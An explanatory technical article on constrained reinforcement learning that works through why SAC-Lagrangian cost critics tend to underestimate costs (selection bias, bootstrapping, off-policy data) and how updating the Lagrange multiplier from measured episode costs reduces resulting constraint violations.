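# How constrained reinforcement learning agents exploit errors in learned cost critics

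## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost critic

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, to collect as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, called cost, under a fixed limit. Reward might measure how fast the robot runs, and cost how often it exceeds a speed limit. Much of an action's cost arrives later, so many algorithms use a neural network, the cost critic (called a "safety critic" in many papers), to estimate the cost that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. Training then shifts the agent towards actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. If the critic underestimates the cost of the actions the agent comes to prefer, the agent can meet the limit according to the estimates but exceed it in practice.

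In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a common algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian (SAC-Lag), on two simulated control tasks. During training, they compared the cost critic's estimates with the cost the agent actually incurred, which they measured by running the current policy for 100 test episodes (an episode is one complete run of the task) and averaging the discounted costs. The critic's estimates were far below the measured values, and the agent did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

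SAC-Lag does not exceed its cost limit in every environment. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, ran it on simulated running robots with a limit of 25 per episode and measured average costs of about 14 for a four-legged "ant" and 7 for a "half-cheetah". On the ant, SAC-Lag earned only 55% of the reward that their own method earned at an even lower cost, so it made poor use of its allowance. Staying under the limit also does not prove that the critic was accurate.

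### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model for constrained reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next, a reward function r(s, a), a cost function c(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a cost limit d. At each time step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward, a cost and a new state. The agent picks actions using its policy π, which usually gives a probability to each action instead of selecting a single one.

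Two value functions summarise what follows from an action. The reward value Q_r(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The cost value Q_c(s, a) is the same thing for costs:

Q_c(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], starting from s and a.

The agent must find the policy that maximises the expected Q_r among those whose expected Q_c is at most d. Neither function is known in advance, so the reward critic learns an approximation of Q_r and the cost critic learns an approximation of Q_c.

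The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, so single episodes may exceed it. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with two time steps and a limit of 1.95. At each step the agent can move, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, which has no reward or cost. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8 and satisfies the constraint, although 81% of its episodes have a cost of 2. When a paper reports that a policy broke its limit, it normally means that the average cost over many test episodes was too high.

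Discounting also changes the scale of the limit. Benchmarks state it as a total per episode, while the critic estimates a discounted sum. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, convert one to the other with

d = d_episode × (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of steps in an episode. This is the discounted sum that results when the permitted cost is spread evenly over the episode. With 1,000 steps, γ = 0.99 and an episode limit of 25, d comes to about 2.5. On that scale small errors matter: an estimate that is too low by 0.5 corresponds to 5 units of cost per episode.

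To handle the constraint, most off-policy methods fold it into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[Q_r − λ(Q_c − d)].

The multiplier λ sets how much weight the objective gives to cost. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracketed term is positive, and raising λ worsens the objective without limit. If the policy stays under the limit, the best λ is zero, so only reward counts. In practice, an algorithm alternates between a small step that improves the policy at the current λ and a small step that adjusts λ. Wu and colleagues call such methods primal-dual, after the two alternating steps.

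*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) expresses the learned cost value as the true value plus a gap, and points out that an overall offset can shift the effective threshold. Suppose the gap averages −0.5 in the example above. The multiplier stops rising once the estimate reaches 2.5, at which point the true value is 3.0 and the cost per episode is about 30 instead of 25. The algorithm therefore enforces a looser constraint than its designer specified.

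### One training step of SAC-Lagrangian

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its behaviour somewhat random, so that it keeps trying new things. SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier. Yang and colleagues credit it to Ha and co-workers in 2020, who limited cost at every time step. The version Yang and colleagues describe limits long-run cost instead, and most later work uses that version.

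1. **Act.** The agent draws an action from its current policy and carries it out. The environment returns a reward, a cost and the next state.

2. **Store the transition.** The algorithm saves the state, action, reward, cost and next state in a large memory, the replay buffer. Every later operation in the step works on a random batch drawn from this buffer.

3. **Update the reward critics.** SAC trains two of them. For each stored transition the algorithm draws a fresh action a′ from the current policy at the next state s′, and moves both critics towards r + γ(the smaller of their two estimates at s′ and a′, plus the randomness bonus). Taking the smaller estimate guards against values that are too high.

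4. **Update the cost critic.** Its target is c + γQ_c(s′, a′), the observed cost plus the critic's own discounted estimate for what comes next. Training an estimate on a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. It spares the agent from waiting until the end of an episode to learn, but an error at s′ passes into the value for s, and from there to earlier states. *This is the first use of the cost critic's output.* (The estimate in the target comes from a slowly updated copy of the network, which steadies training and leaves the dependence in place.)

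5. **Update the policy.** For each state in the batch the current policy proposes an action, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to lower α log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + λQ_c(s, a). The first term is the randomness bonus with its weight α; the others favour high estimated reward and low estimated cost. *This is the second use.* Because the policy moves towards actions with low estimates, it also tends to move towards actions whose estimates are low by mistake, the selection effect.

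6. **Update the multiplier.** The algorithm averages the cost critic's estimates over the batch and compares the result with d. If the average is higher, λ rises; if it is lower, λ falls, though never below zero. *This is the third use.*

In steps 3 to 6, the algorithm never checks the critic against the total cost of a finished episode. Some variants do so in step 6. Keswani and colleagues, for instance, set the multiplier from the measured costs of recent episodes, which removes critic error from that update but leaves it in steps 4 and 5.

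The loop can correct an underestimated cost. If the policy takes an action because its estimated cost is too low, the environment returns the real cost, and the new transition enters the buffer for the critic to learn from. The speed of correction depends on how much new data arrives and how much old data is in the buffer. In their navigation experiments, Li and colleagues used a buffer that held up to a million transitions and sampled 256 at a time, so when the buffer is full, a given batch rarely includes any particular new transition. Many algorithms also repeat steps 3 to 6 several times for each action in the environment. Wu and colleagues repeated them 20 times per action for most tasks in their method, which modifies SAC-Lag.

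### On-policy and off-policy learning

SAC-Lagrangian is an off-policy method, meaning that it learns from transitions collected by earlier versions of its policy. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the PPO algorithm, is an on-policy method, so it uses only data from the current policy. It gathers a batch of episodes, updates the policy, then discards the batch and gathers a new one.

On-policy learning makes the constraint easier to check, because the algorithm can directly compare the current policy's cost in the episodes just collected with the limit. Off-policy learning lacks this direct check. The buffer holds actions that older policies took, while steps 4 and 5 evaluate the critic on actions that the current policy prefers. Where the two differ, the critic has little data, and its errors are likely to be larger. The states in the batch also come from older policies, so the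 average in step 6 is not quite the quantity that the constraint limits.

Off-policy methods are attractive for their sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given number of interactions. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that SAC-Lagrangian needs fewer samples than early methods such as constrained policy optimisation but suffers from biased value estimates, while PPO-Lagrangian updates its policy more steadily but needs more data. Collecting extra data in a simulator takes only computing time, but each additional trial on a road or in a hospital risks causing harm.

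An off-policy method with a biased cost critic can still be safer to train than an on-policy one. Li and colleagues trained a simulated car for 512,000 steps in three traffic scenarios and counted collisions and departures from the road during training. An on-policy Lagrangian method had 3,697 when overtaking, 4,969 at an intersection and 5,513 at a T-junction, while SAC-Lag, which is off-policy, had 1,570, 1,755 and 1,965. SAC-Lag also crashed less in tests after training, with 33 collisions against 183 in 2,000 runs at the intersection. They trained each method only once per scenario, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the gap is wide in all three.

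On-policy methods can still have this problem, since they too may rely on a learned cost value. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost values as a key factor in violations during training. Li and colleagues note that its proposed remedy was first built for on-policy algorithms.

### The benchmark tasks

Most experiments on cost critics use one of two families of simulated tasks. Both are now available in Safety-Gymnasium, a package that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed from OpenAI's Safety Gym.

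In the navigation tasks, a small robot navigates a flat area using a simulated range sensor. It may have to reach a series of goals, press the right button out of four, or push a box to a target. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for arriving, after which the goal moves. The harder version contains ten hazard zones and ten fragile vases, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page defines the costs. Entering a hazard zone incurs a cost that grows towards the centre. Pressing a wrong button or touching a pillar also incurs a cost. These costs are sparse, so the critic must learn about danger from the few steps that incur one.

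The locomotion tasks put a speed limit on simulated walking and running robots. Reward increases with speed, so it conflicts with the constraint, and the agent incurs costs often unless it learns to slow down. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page defines the cost as 1 for every step above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is half the top speed of an agent trained with ordinary PPO for a million steps, which is 2.62 for the ant and 0.74 for the one-legged hopper. In Ji and colleagues' tests, an ant trained with unconstrained PPO exceeded the threshold on about 958 steps in 1,000, for a total cost 38 times the limit of 25. On the easiest point-robot navigation task with hazards, the same algorithm's total cost was not quite twice the limit.

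Results from different papers on the same task should be compared with care because the setups can differ. In locomotion, Wu and colleagues used the robot's speed as the cost, so their figures do not count steps. In navigation, Li and colleagues followed earlier work in making each simulated time step 2.5 times as long, which shortens an episode to 400 steps. They also set the limit at 10 instead of 25.

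### Critic error and other causes of violation

An agent can exceed its cost limit even when its critic is accurate. Liu and colleagues describe how the multiplier falls once the policy is inside the limit, so reward begins to dominate and the policy drifts out again. An agent that tries unfamiliar actions while collecting data may also incur costs that its final policy would avoid. A violation alone is therefore weak evidence that the critic's estimates are wrong. Comparing the critic's output with the cost of real episodes, as Wu and colleagues did, gives direct evidence.

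Critic error also differs from a badly chosen cost function. It is a mistake in the learned estimate of future summed cost, and the cost signal itself is assumed to be correct. When Li and colleagues gave their simulated car a smaller penalty for traffic violations than for collisions, it learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding other vehicles. A perfect critic would not have prevented this, because leaving the road had a lower total cost under the penalties they had set. Measuring the cost of test episodes exposes critic error, but it would not have exposed this problem, because the car's measured cost would have been low.

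## Why choosing actions by a noisy cost estimate favours underestimated costs

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and a cost critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. Each estimate is unbiased, since it averages 10. An agent that minimises estimated cost picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 11 only if both estimates are 11, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is 9. The estimated cost of the chosen action therefore averages 9.5, although its true cost is 10.

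### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this effect for rewards. They studied Q-learning, an algorithm that trains its value estimates on the observed reward plus the discounted value of whichever next action looks best. They showed that the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate on its own is right on average. With costs the agent wants the lowest estimate, so the bias changes sign. Let Q_c(s, a) be the true cost value and e(a) the critic's error on action a, with mean zero. Then

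E[min over a of (Q_c(s, a) + e(a))] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s, a).

The lowest estimate cannot exceed the estimate for any particular action, so its average cannot exceed that action's average estimate, which equals the action's true cost. This holds for every action, including the one with the lowest true cost, even if the errors are dependent or differ in size. Wu and colleagues use this inequality to explain why SAC-Lagrangian underestimates costs.

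How far the minimum falls below the true cost depends on the errors. Thrun and Schwartz solved a simple case that carries over directly. Take m actions with the same true cost, whose errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. All m errors exceed a value x with probability ((ε − x)/2ε)^m. Integrating this probability over x from −ε to ε gives 2ε/(m + 1), which is the average distance from the bottom of the range to the smallest error. The expected error of the minimum is therefore

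−ε + 2ε/(m + 1) = −ε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

With only one action available, the cost estimate is unbiased. With two actions, the estimate for the chosen action is too low by ε/3 on average. This average error grows to 2ε/3 with five actions and about 0.9ε with twenty.

The bias is largest when all actions have the same true cost. If one action's true cost is lower than all the others by more than 2ε, that action always has the lowest estimate and the minimum is unbiased. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to almost equally good places, and smaller in games, where few moves are good. Simulated robots are closer to the navigation case, since a slightly different steering angle usually makes little difference to future cost.

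### Accumulation through bootstrapping

With five actions and ε = 0.2, the expected error is −0.13, which would hardly matter if it occurred once. Bootstrapping repeats it, because the target for each state contains the estimate for the next one. Write b for ε(m − 1)/(m + 1), and suppose that a selection bias of −b enters each time the critic passes a value back by one step (a "backup"). After one backup the error is −γb. The next target contains this error plus a new −b, and discounting multiplies both by γ, so the error becomes −(γ + γ²)b. After k backups it is

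−b(γ + γ² + … + γ^k),

which approaches −γb/(1 − γ) as k grows.

For γ = 0.95, the error settles near −2.53 and reaches half that value after about 14 backups. Once the error has settled, an action with a true cost of 10 has an estimate of about 7.47, so it meets a limit of 8. Raising γ to 0.99 changes the final error to −13.2. If the cost is a steady 0.5 per step, the true cost value of the same behaviour also rises, from 10 to 50, so the estimate is still too low by about a quarter.

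Assuming the same bias at every backup is a simplification. States in which one action clearly has the lowest cost add little or no bias, so −2.53 is the largest bias that errors of this size and kind can produce. Accumulated errors can still be large. Thrun and Schwartz trained several function approximators on a simulated robot task in which no reward exceeded 1, and one type of network often learned values too high by 10 or more. They expected less bias from targets that include several observed rewards, because such targets rely less on the estimate.

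Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, derived a version of accumulation that does not involve a minimum. A trained critic never matches its targets exactly. Let δ_t be the amount by which its estimate falls short of its target at step t. Substituting each estimate into the one before it gives, for costs,

Q̂_c(s, a) = E[(c₀ − δ₀) + γ(c₁ − δ₁) + γ²(c₂ − δ₂) + …],

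where Q̂_c is the critic's estimate and the average is over the current policy's behaviour. The estimate equals the true cost value minus the discounted sum of all the shortfalls along the way. With γ = 0.99, an average shortfall of 0.005 per step lowers the estimate by 0.5, which on the benchmark scale described earlier corresponds to 5 units of cost in a 1,000-step episode. Shortfalls that average zero would cancel out. A policy that moves towards actions with low estimates makes them lean to one side, because it moves towards the actions on which the critic falls short.

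### Policy updates without an explicit minimum

SAC-Lagrangian's actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque on a joint. Each policy update shifts them slightly in a direction that improves the objective, rather than searching for the action with the lowest cost estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that such small shifts also lead to overestimated rewards. Gao, Ding and colleagues extended the argument to costs in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*.

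Imagine two updates of the same small size, both starting from the current policy. One moves the policy in the direction in which the critic's estimate Q̂_c falls fastest, and produces a policy π_est. The other uses the true cost value Q_c, which no real algorithm knows, and produces π_true. Three inequalities then hold on average over states:

1. **E[Q̂_c(s, π_est(s))] ≤ E[Q̂_c(s, π_true(s))].** The first update took the steepest way down the estimate, so π_est has an estimated cost at least as low as that of π_true.
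2. **E[Q̂_c(s, π_true(s))] ≤ E[Q_c(s, π_true(s))].** This is an assumption: on average, the critic does not overestimate the cost of π_true.
3. **E[Q_c(s, π_true(s))] ≤ E[Q_c(s, π_est(s))].** The second update took the steepest way down the true cost, so π_true has a true cost at least as low as that of π_est.

Joined together, they give E[Q̂_c(s, π_est(s))] ≤ E[Q_c(s, π_est(s))]. The estimated cost of the updated policy is at most its true cost.

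The argument holds only for small steps, because the steepest direction is guaranteed to be the best one only close to the starting point. Fujimoto and colleagues also scaled both updates to the same length. Without that scaling, they needed the stronger condition that the critic is right on average for every policy on a stretch between the current policy and π_true.

The second inequality matters most in practice. A critic that is unbiased or already underestimates costs satisfies it, but one that overestimates costs by enough does not. The argument therefore does not cover such a critic, and methods that deliberately raise cost estimates rely on this exception.

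The proof does not determine the size of the bias, which could even be zero. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that it may be minimal in any single update, but they are concerned that it can build up over many updates and that a feedback loop forms, in which the critic rates a poor action too favourably and the next policy update makes that action more likely. The critic's targets are part of this loop because they use the critic's estimate for an action that the policy prefers partly because of that estimate. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this reuse of estimates as a source of bias in reward targets, and uses a separately trained critic to check the value of the action that the first critics selected.

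Gao and colleagues' version covers updates that only reduce cost, which some constrained algorithms make while they are over the cost limit. SAC-Lagrangian instead improves Q_r − λQ_c in every update. The same three inequalities apply to that combined quantity, but they show only that the reward error minus λ times the cost error is at least zero on average. That combined error could come entirely from the reward critic, so the cost critic need not underestimate costs.

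### How the multiplier divides the bias between reward and cost

Li and colleagues observe that the Lagrangian favours both overestimated reward and underestimated cost. A small model, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how the balance between the two depends on λ.

Suppose m actions have the same true reward value and the same true cost value. The reward critic's errors x_i and the cost critic's errors e_i are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviations σ_r and σ_c. The policy picks the action with the highest estimated Q_r − λQ_c. Because the true values are equal, this is the action with the highest score x_i − λe_i.

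Each score is normal with variance σ_r² + λ²σ_c². The highest of m scores therefore averages κ_m√(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²), where κ_m is the expected maximum of m standard normal variables (about 1.16 for m = 5). The remaining question is how much of a high score comes from the cost error. For normal variables, the expected cost error given the score is the score multiplied by their covariance and divided by the variance of the score, which means multiplying by −λσ_c²/(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²). The result is

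expected cost error of the chosen action = −λσ_c²κ_m / √(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²).

The same steps give an expected reward error of σ_r²κ_m / √(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²). With five actions and both standard deviations equal to 1, the values are:

| λ | Expected cost error | Expected reward error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | −0.12 | 1.16 |
| 1 | −0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −1.10 | 0.37 |

When λ is zero, the policy ignores cost, so it has no tendency to choose actions with underestimated costs. As λ grows, this tendency strengthens and the expected cost error approaches −κ_mσ_c, the value for an agent that only minimises cost.

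When actions differ in true cost, raising the multiplier λ also favours actions with lower true cost. If the true costs are independent and normal with standard deviation τ, the reduction in estimated cost consists of a real reduction and estimation error in the ratio τ² to σ_c². When τ equals σ_c, a higher λ does make the agent safer, but only half of the reduction in estimated cost is real, so the multiplier stops rising too early.

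SAC adds a bonus for randomness, with weight α. If the policy could take any form, the update would give each action a probability proportional to exp((Q̂_r − λQ̂_c)/α). Underestimating an action's cost therefore still makes the action more likely, though a large α reduces this effect.

### Passing a limit by chance

A cost limit can favour actions with underestimated costs even if the agent doesn't try to reduce cost. For example, *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) proposes a planner that searches through possible sequences of actions and discards branches whose predicted total cost is above a limit. Among the remaining branches, the deployed planner considers only reward.

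Suppose such an agent has a cost limit of 10 and can choose between ten high-reward actions, each with a true cost of 11, and a safe action with a low reward. The critic's errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. An unsafe action looks safe if its error is below −1, which has a probability of about 0.31. The probability that all ten look unsafe is about 0.69¹⁰, or 0.025. At least one therefore looks safe with a probability of about 0.975, and the agent chooses an unsafe action for its higher reward. The unsafe actions that look safe have an average error of −2.28, so their estimated cost averages about 8.7.

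A more accurate critic makes this less likely, but having more actions to choose from can undo the improvement. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a single action passes with probability 0.023, at least one of ten such actions with probability 0.21, and at least one of a hundred with probability 0.90. Lan, Pan and colleagues make the equivalent point about rewards in *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020), where having more actions makes it more likely that one has a high estimate by chance.

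### Errors on actions that the buffer lacks

In all these calculations, the bias grows with the size of the errors, and an off-policy critic's errors tend to be largest on actions the current policy has only recently started to prefer.

*MAD-TD* (2024) explains why a large replay buffer does not solve this. The buffer may cover the paths of both an old policy and a new one well, yet contain no example of the new policy's action in a state that only the old policy visited. Updating the critic for the states that lead there still requires a value for that action, and the buffer has no observed transition to correct it. For example, suppose a simulated car's early policies always braked before a junction and its current policy accelerates. The critic must estimate the cost of accelerating from stored examples of braking. If its estimate is too low, the target for approaching the junction is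 also too low, and the policy update makes accelerating more likely.

Unfamiliar actions are also disproportionately common among those with the lowest estimates. In the threshold example, a familiar action with an error standard deviation of 0.5 had a 0.023 probability of being estimated within the limit. If the buffer contains few actions like it and the standard deviation is 4, that probability rises to 0.40, although the action's true cost is the same. The agent is therefore more likely to choose the action its critic has the least data on.

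The problem is most severe in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of stored transitions. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that such datasets can lead to underestimated cost values, and treats zero-mean error as the ideal case. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related argument, about rewards, that the learned policy inevitably proposes actions missing from the data and that errors on those actions accumulate through the targets. It therefore builds the targets from actions whose values are less uncertain.

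An agent that collects new data can come close to this situation if it trains many times between actions. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) describes how replaying old data too much often makes critic errors worse. With the 20 updates per action that Wu and colleagues used for most tasks, the policy can move some way towards an action whose cost is underestimated before the agent gets any evidence about it from the environment.

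### When trying an action corrects its estimate

New data can correct the critic's errors only on actions that the agent tries. For rewards, *Stealing That Free Lunch* notes that agents tend to correct overestimates because they visit places that look good, while underestimates persist because agents avoid places that look bad. With costs, the underestimated actions are the ones that look good, so agents try them and can correct those estimates.

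Parthasarathy and colleagues base a convergence argument on this. When the critic underestimates the cost of a branch, the planner may follow that branch in an accurate simulator and produce an unsafe run. That run joins the training data, and the next version of the critic no longer underestimates the branch. After enough rounds, the remaining errors are overestimates, which make the planner overcautious but safe. The violations are harmless because they happen in simulation. In the threshold example, about three of the ten unsafe actions look safe at the start, so an agent that corrects one action at a time would need about three violations to rule them out.

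Collecting data about an action does not always correct its estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) examines when it does. In a task that ends after a single action, the observed outcome is itself the training target, so trying an overrated action brings its estimate closer to the truth. With bootstrapping, the target depends on the estimate for the next state, and if that estimate is wrong, the critic will keep learning the wrong value however often the agent repeats the action.

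Their example is a tree of seven states with two actions in each, where the agent receives a reward only at the end of a branch. Every episode starts at the root, so the agent visits the root most often and each end state least often. The errors originate in the end states, and the algorithm corrects them slowly while copying the wrong values back towards the root. The function approximator also treats some states as alike, so an update to one can spoil a correct value in another.

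Kumar and colleagues proved that for some problems of this kind, the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, even when the algorithm has every possible transition available. They also ran tests on small problems with known true values. For long periods of training, errors tended to increase in the states that the policy visited most. Learning was still unstable with a replay buffer, and sparse rewards made the problem worse.

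Their experiments concerned rewards, but navigation tasks with hazard zones have a similar structure. The robot may need many steps to approach a hazard, and it incurs the cost only when it enters. If the critic underestimates the cost at the edge of the zone, it will also underestimate the cost of driving towards the zone, and repeated approaches will not correct this error until the estimate at the edge improves. Correction is much faster when the cost immediately follows the action, as when a running robot exceeds its speed limit.

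### The unknown size of the bias

The numerical results above assume that errors on different actions are independent, which is unrealistic for a neural network. Similar actions pass through the same weights, so a network that underestimates the cost of one steering angle will usually underestimate the cost of nearby angles too. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected minimum of m normal errors is −σ_cκ_m√(1 − ρ). With five actions and σ_c = 1, this is −1.16 for independent errors, −0.37 for a correlation of 0.9, and zero if all actions share the same error. Correlation does not remove the shared part of the error, which may average zero over many training runs but can make every estimate in a region too low or too high in a single run.

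Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that approximation errors are generally dependent and that the effect on the bias is hard to quantify. Zou and colleagues prove error bounds for reward targets without assuming that errors are independent between actions, but they assume limits on the size of the critics' errors instead. They also note that disagreement between two critics cannot reveal an error that both share.

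The number of actions, m, has no exact counterpart in continuous control either. The underestimation there depends on how sharply the estimate varies from one action to the next. A jagged estimate has more separate low points that could arise by chance than a smooth one, though a policy that moves in small steps may never reach the lowest. To keep policies from settling on narrow peaks in the reward estimate, Fujimoto and colleagues smoothed it by adding a little random noise to the actions in the critic's targets.

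A trained critic can underestimate costs for reasons other than selection. For example, a network whose outputs start near zero underestimates any positive cost until training corrects it, even if the policy never changes. Measuring the bias in a trained agent therefore does not show how much of it comes from selection. That requires an experiment that changes how the critic influences the choice of actions.

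## Why cost errors differ from reward errors

The bias towards underestimated costs has the same mathematical cause as the bias towards overestimated rewards, with the sign reversed. Wu and colleagues argue that the consequences differ because a constrained algorithm uses the two estimates differently. Reward estimates can be far from the true values and still improve the policy if they rank the actions correctly. The algorithm also compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so the estimate's actual value matters.

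### When the right order is not enough

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the critic underestimates the cost of every action in every state by exactly 3. An action with a true cost of 12 has an estimate of 9, and one with a true cost of 15 has an estimate of 12. The difference between any two actions is still correct, so for a given multiplier λ, the policy update is the same as with a perfect critic.

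SAC-Lagrangian, however, also uses the critic to update λ, so the offset raises the effective limit, as in the earlier example. When the true cost is between 10 and 13, the policy exceeds the limit but λ still falls, so training settles at a true cost of 13.

The same error in the reward critic would have no effect on training. The policy update depends on differences in estimated value between actions, which a constant error does not change, and the multiplier update does not use the reward critic. If the cost critic were instead too high by 3, training would settle at a true cost of 7. The agent would be safe but leave part of its cost allowance unused, and probably earn less reward.

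With γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.03 per step is enough to sustain an error of −3, even though discounting shrinks the error at every backup.

Each update moves the multiplier λ by a small step in proportion to the gap between the estimated cost and the limit, so errors that alternate in sign largely cancel out, but persistent errors do not. Wu and colleagues therefore overstate the danger of brief errors when they warn that even a slight cost error can produce a completely wrong multiplier. They reason that the best λ is zero on one side of the limit and infinite on the other.

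### Reward learning also needs accurate differences

The argument's weak point is that real critics rarely make constant errors. The selection effect depends on errors that differ between actions, and such errors can make the critic rank actions in the wrong order. That harms reward learning too, which is why Fujimoto and colleagues set out to reduce overestimated rewards.

In a constrained problem, a reward critic can rank actions correctly by reward and still lead the policy to prefer the wrong one. Suppose action A has a reward value of 10 and a cost value of 4, action B has 8 and 2, and the multiplier λ is 0.8. A scores 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 and B scores 8 − 1.6 = 6.4, so the policy prefers A. If the reward critic estimates A's reward value at 9, A still ranks above B on reward, but its score falls to 5.8 and the policy prefers B. Halving λ would restore the preference for A, because the critic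 has halved the reward difference between the two actions. Across many actions, a change in λ can correct the error only if the critic shrinks all reward differences by the same factor.

Reward errors can lead the agent to a bad policy, but they need not make it break the cost limit. If the cost critic is accurate, the Lagrange multiplier λ keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds the limit, however poor the reward estimates are, and this pushes the agent towards a permitted policy. If the critic underestimates cost, λ can stop rising while the policy still exceeds the limit.

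In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained existing off-policy methods on the hopper and on a button-pressing task with 1, 10 or 20 updates per action. More updates improved the reward but not compliance with the cost limit. This result is consistent with a difference between cost and reward errors, but it does not isolate the cost critic, because the extra updates also changed the reward critic and the policy.

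### Two routes from the critic to behaviour

The cost critic influences the agent's behavior in two ways. It determines which actions count as low-cost in the policy update, and it also determines the multiplier λ, which sets how much weight the update gives to cost. An algorithm can remove the second influence by setting λ from the measured cost of real episodes.

Using the true cost to update the multiplier λ largely solves the problem when the critic has a constant error of −3. A true cost of 13 now counts as 13, so λ rises until the true cost falls to 10. The critic's estimate is then 7, but it doesn't affect the update. A proportional error also cancels out. If the critic's estimate is 70% of the true cost for every action, λ settles at about 1.43 times its correct value, so the product of λ and the estimate is correct for every action.

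Errors that differ between actions remain. The following example, which is an illustration and not a published result, has a cost limit of 10 and a critic that is wrong about only one of three actions:

| Action | Reward value | True cost | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Medium | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With accurate estimates, the agent would choose the medium action, for a reward of 9 and a cost of 10. If the multiplier is updated using the critic's estimates, the fast action appears to meet the limit, and the agent takes it every time, even though its true cost is 16.

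If the multiplier follows measured costs, the violation raises λ. But no value of λ makes the medium action score highest, because the fast action has the same estimated cost and a higher reward. When λ reaches about 1.33, the fast and slow actions have equal scores. A policy that takes each half the time has an average cost of 10, so it meets the limit, but its reward is 6 instead of 9.

The outcome is worse if the error is large enough to reverse the order of the actions' estimated costs. Suppose the estimated cost of the fast action is 3, below that of the slow one. Raising λ then increases the agent's preference for the fast action. The measured cost stays at 16, and λ keeps growing until new data corrects the critic. With measured costs, the critic therefore needs to estimate only the differences between actions correctly, not their actual values, but measured costs cannot compensate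 for a critic that assigns the dangerous action a lower cost than the safe one.

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, switched to updating the multiplier from measured costs after running into this problem. They describe bias in the cost critic as "doubly important" because it affects both the policy's gradient and the multiplier. Their algorithm, Safe SLAC, controls simulated robots from camera images. The camera shows only what is in front of the robot, so a learned model combines past images and actions into an estimate of the hidden state, which the critics take as input.

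In their experiments, the bias was large enough to keep the agent from learning safe policies. They tried the techniques that Fujimoto and colleagues had developed to reduce reward overestimation in the TD3 algorithm, but these did not remove the bias. They attribute it to the agent's limited view, off-policy learning and targets that rely on the critic's estimate after a single step. They then set λ from the total cost of each training episode.

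With this change, Safe SLAC learned policies that stayed within the cost limit of 25 on nearly all six navigation tasks, with three runs per task. The exception was a four-legged robot, whose average cost was slightly above the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made that robot much safer but reduced its reward, so the result still depends on how fast λ changes, even with measured costs.

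This is good evidence that the second route matters in practice, but Hogewind and colleagues give no figures for the failed runs and do not say whether the critic's estimates were too low or too high. The switch also removed any error from converting the episode limit to the critic's discounted scale.

A second study, *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins, 2023), introduced a constrained algorithm that sets its multiplier from the average cost in the most recent epoch, a fixed stretch of training. The study compared this algorithm with constrained versions of SAC and TD3 on navigation tasks. All the methods reached the cost target, but SAC and TD3 earned less reward, which is the pattern the three-action example illustrates. Periodically resetting the SAC and TD3 networks reduced the error in both the reward and cost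 estimates and improved the reward, though not always to the level of the new algorithm.

### Which route existing implementations use

Published methods and code differ in how they update the multiplier, even when they share a name. WCSAC uses the critic's predictions. Hogewind and colleagues describe the 2021 version as averaging these predictions over states from the replay buffer. Keswani and colleagues describe a later version that uses the critic's estimate of the worst outcomes. They point out that if the critic underestimates that risk early in training, the penalty stays too small and the agent exceeds its limit. The SAC-Lagrangian variant in *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024) also compares the critic's estimate with the limit.

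Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, still uses learned cost estimates to update the multiplier, but it tries to correct the ordinary estimate by replacing it with a pessimistic one from several cost critics.

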